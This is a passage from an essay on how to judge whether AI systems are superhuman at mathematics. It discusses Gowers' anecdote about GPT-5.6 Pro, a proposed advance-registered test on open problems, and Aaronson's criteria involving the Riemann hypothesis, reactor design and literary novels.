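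Direct comparisons with individual experts are rarer. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on (The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026)). The comparison is fair in that he and the model worked on the same problems, but two cases he happened to remember are not a representative sample.

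By December 2026, djbinder (2026) had written in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that leading AI systems had "become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". This claim is much narrower than Bostrom's definition, and mathematicians could test it. They could choose a hundred open problems in advance, give them to the best mathematicians and to machines working without people, and count the solutions after a year. If the machines solved 30 and the mathematicians two, few would object to calling the machines superhuman at this task. Yudkowsky's stricter grade would also require the machines to outperform every group of mathematicians, including any who did not take part in the first test.

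In 2022 Aaronson told Davis that the future would belong more to AIs than to us once they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new fusion reactors and write literary masterpieces by the thousand. The Riemann hypothesis now has a certified proof, produced with a person's help. A successful reactor design would be just as easy to recognise, because engineers could build the reactor and measure its power output, though that might take ten years. Judging the novels would require something like Aaronson's jury, and the jury could not tell if the books were good in ways that no human reader could appreciate.
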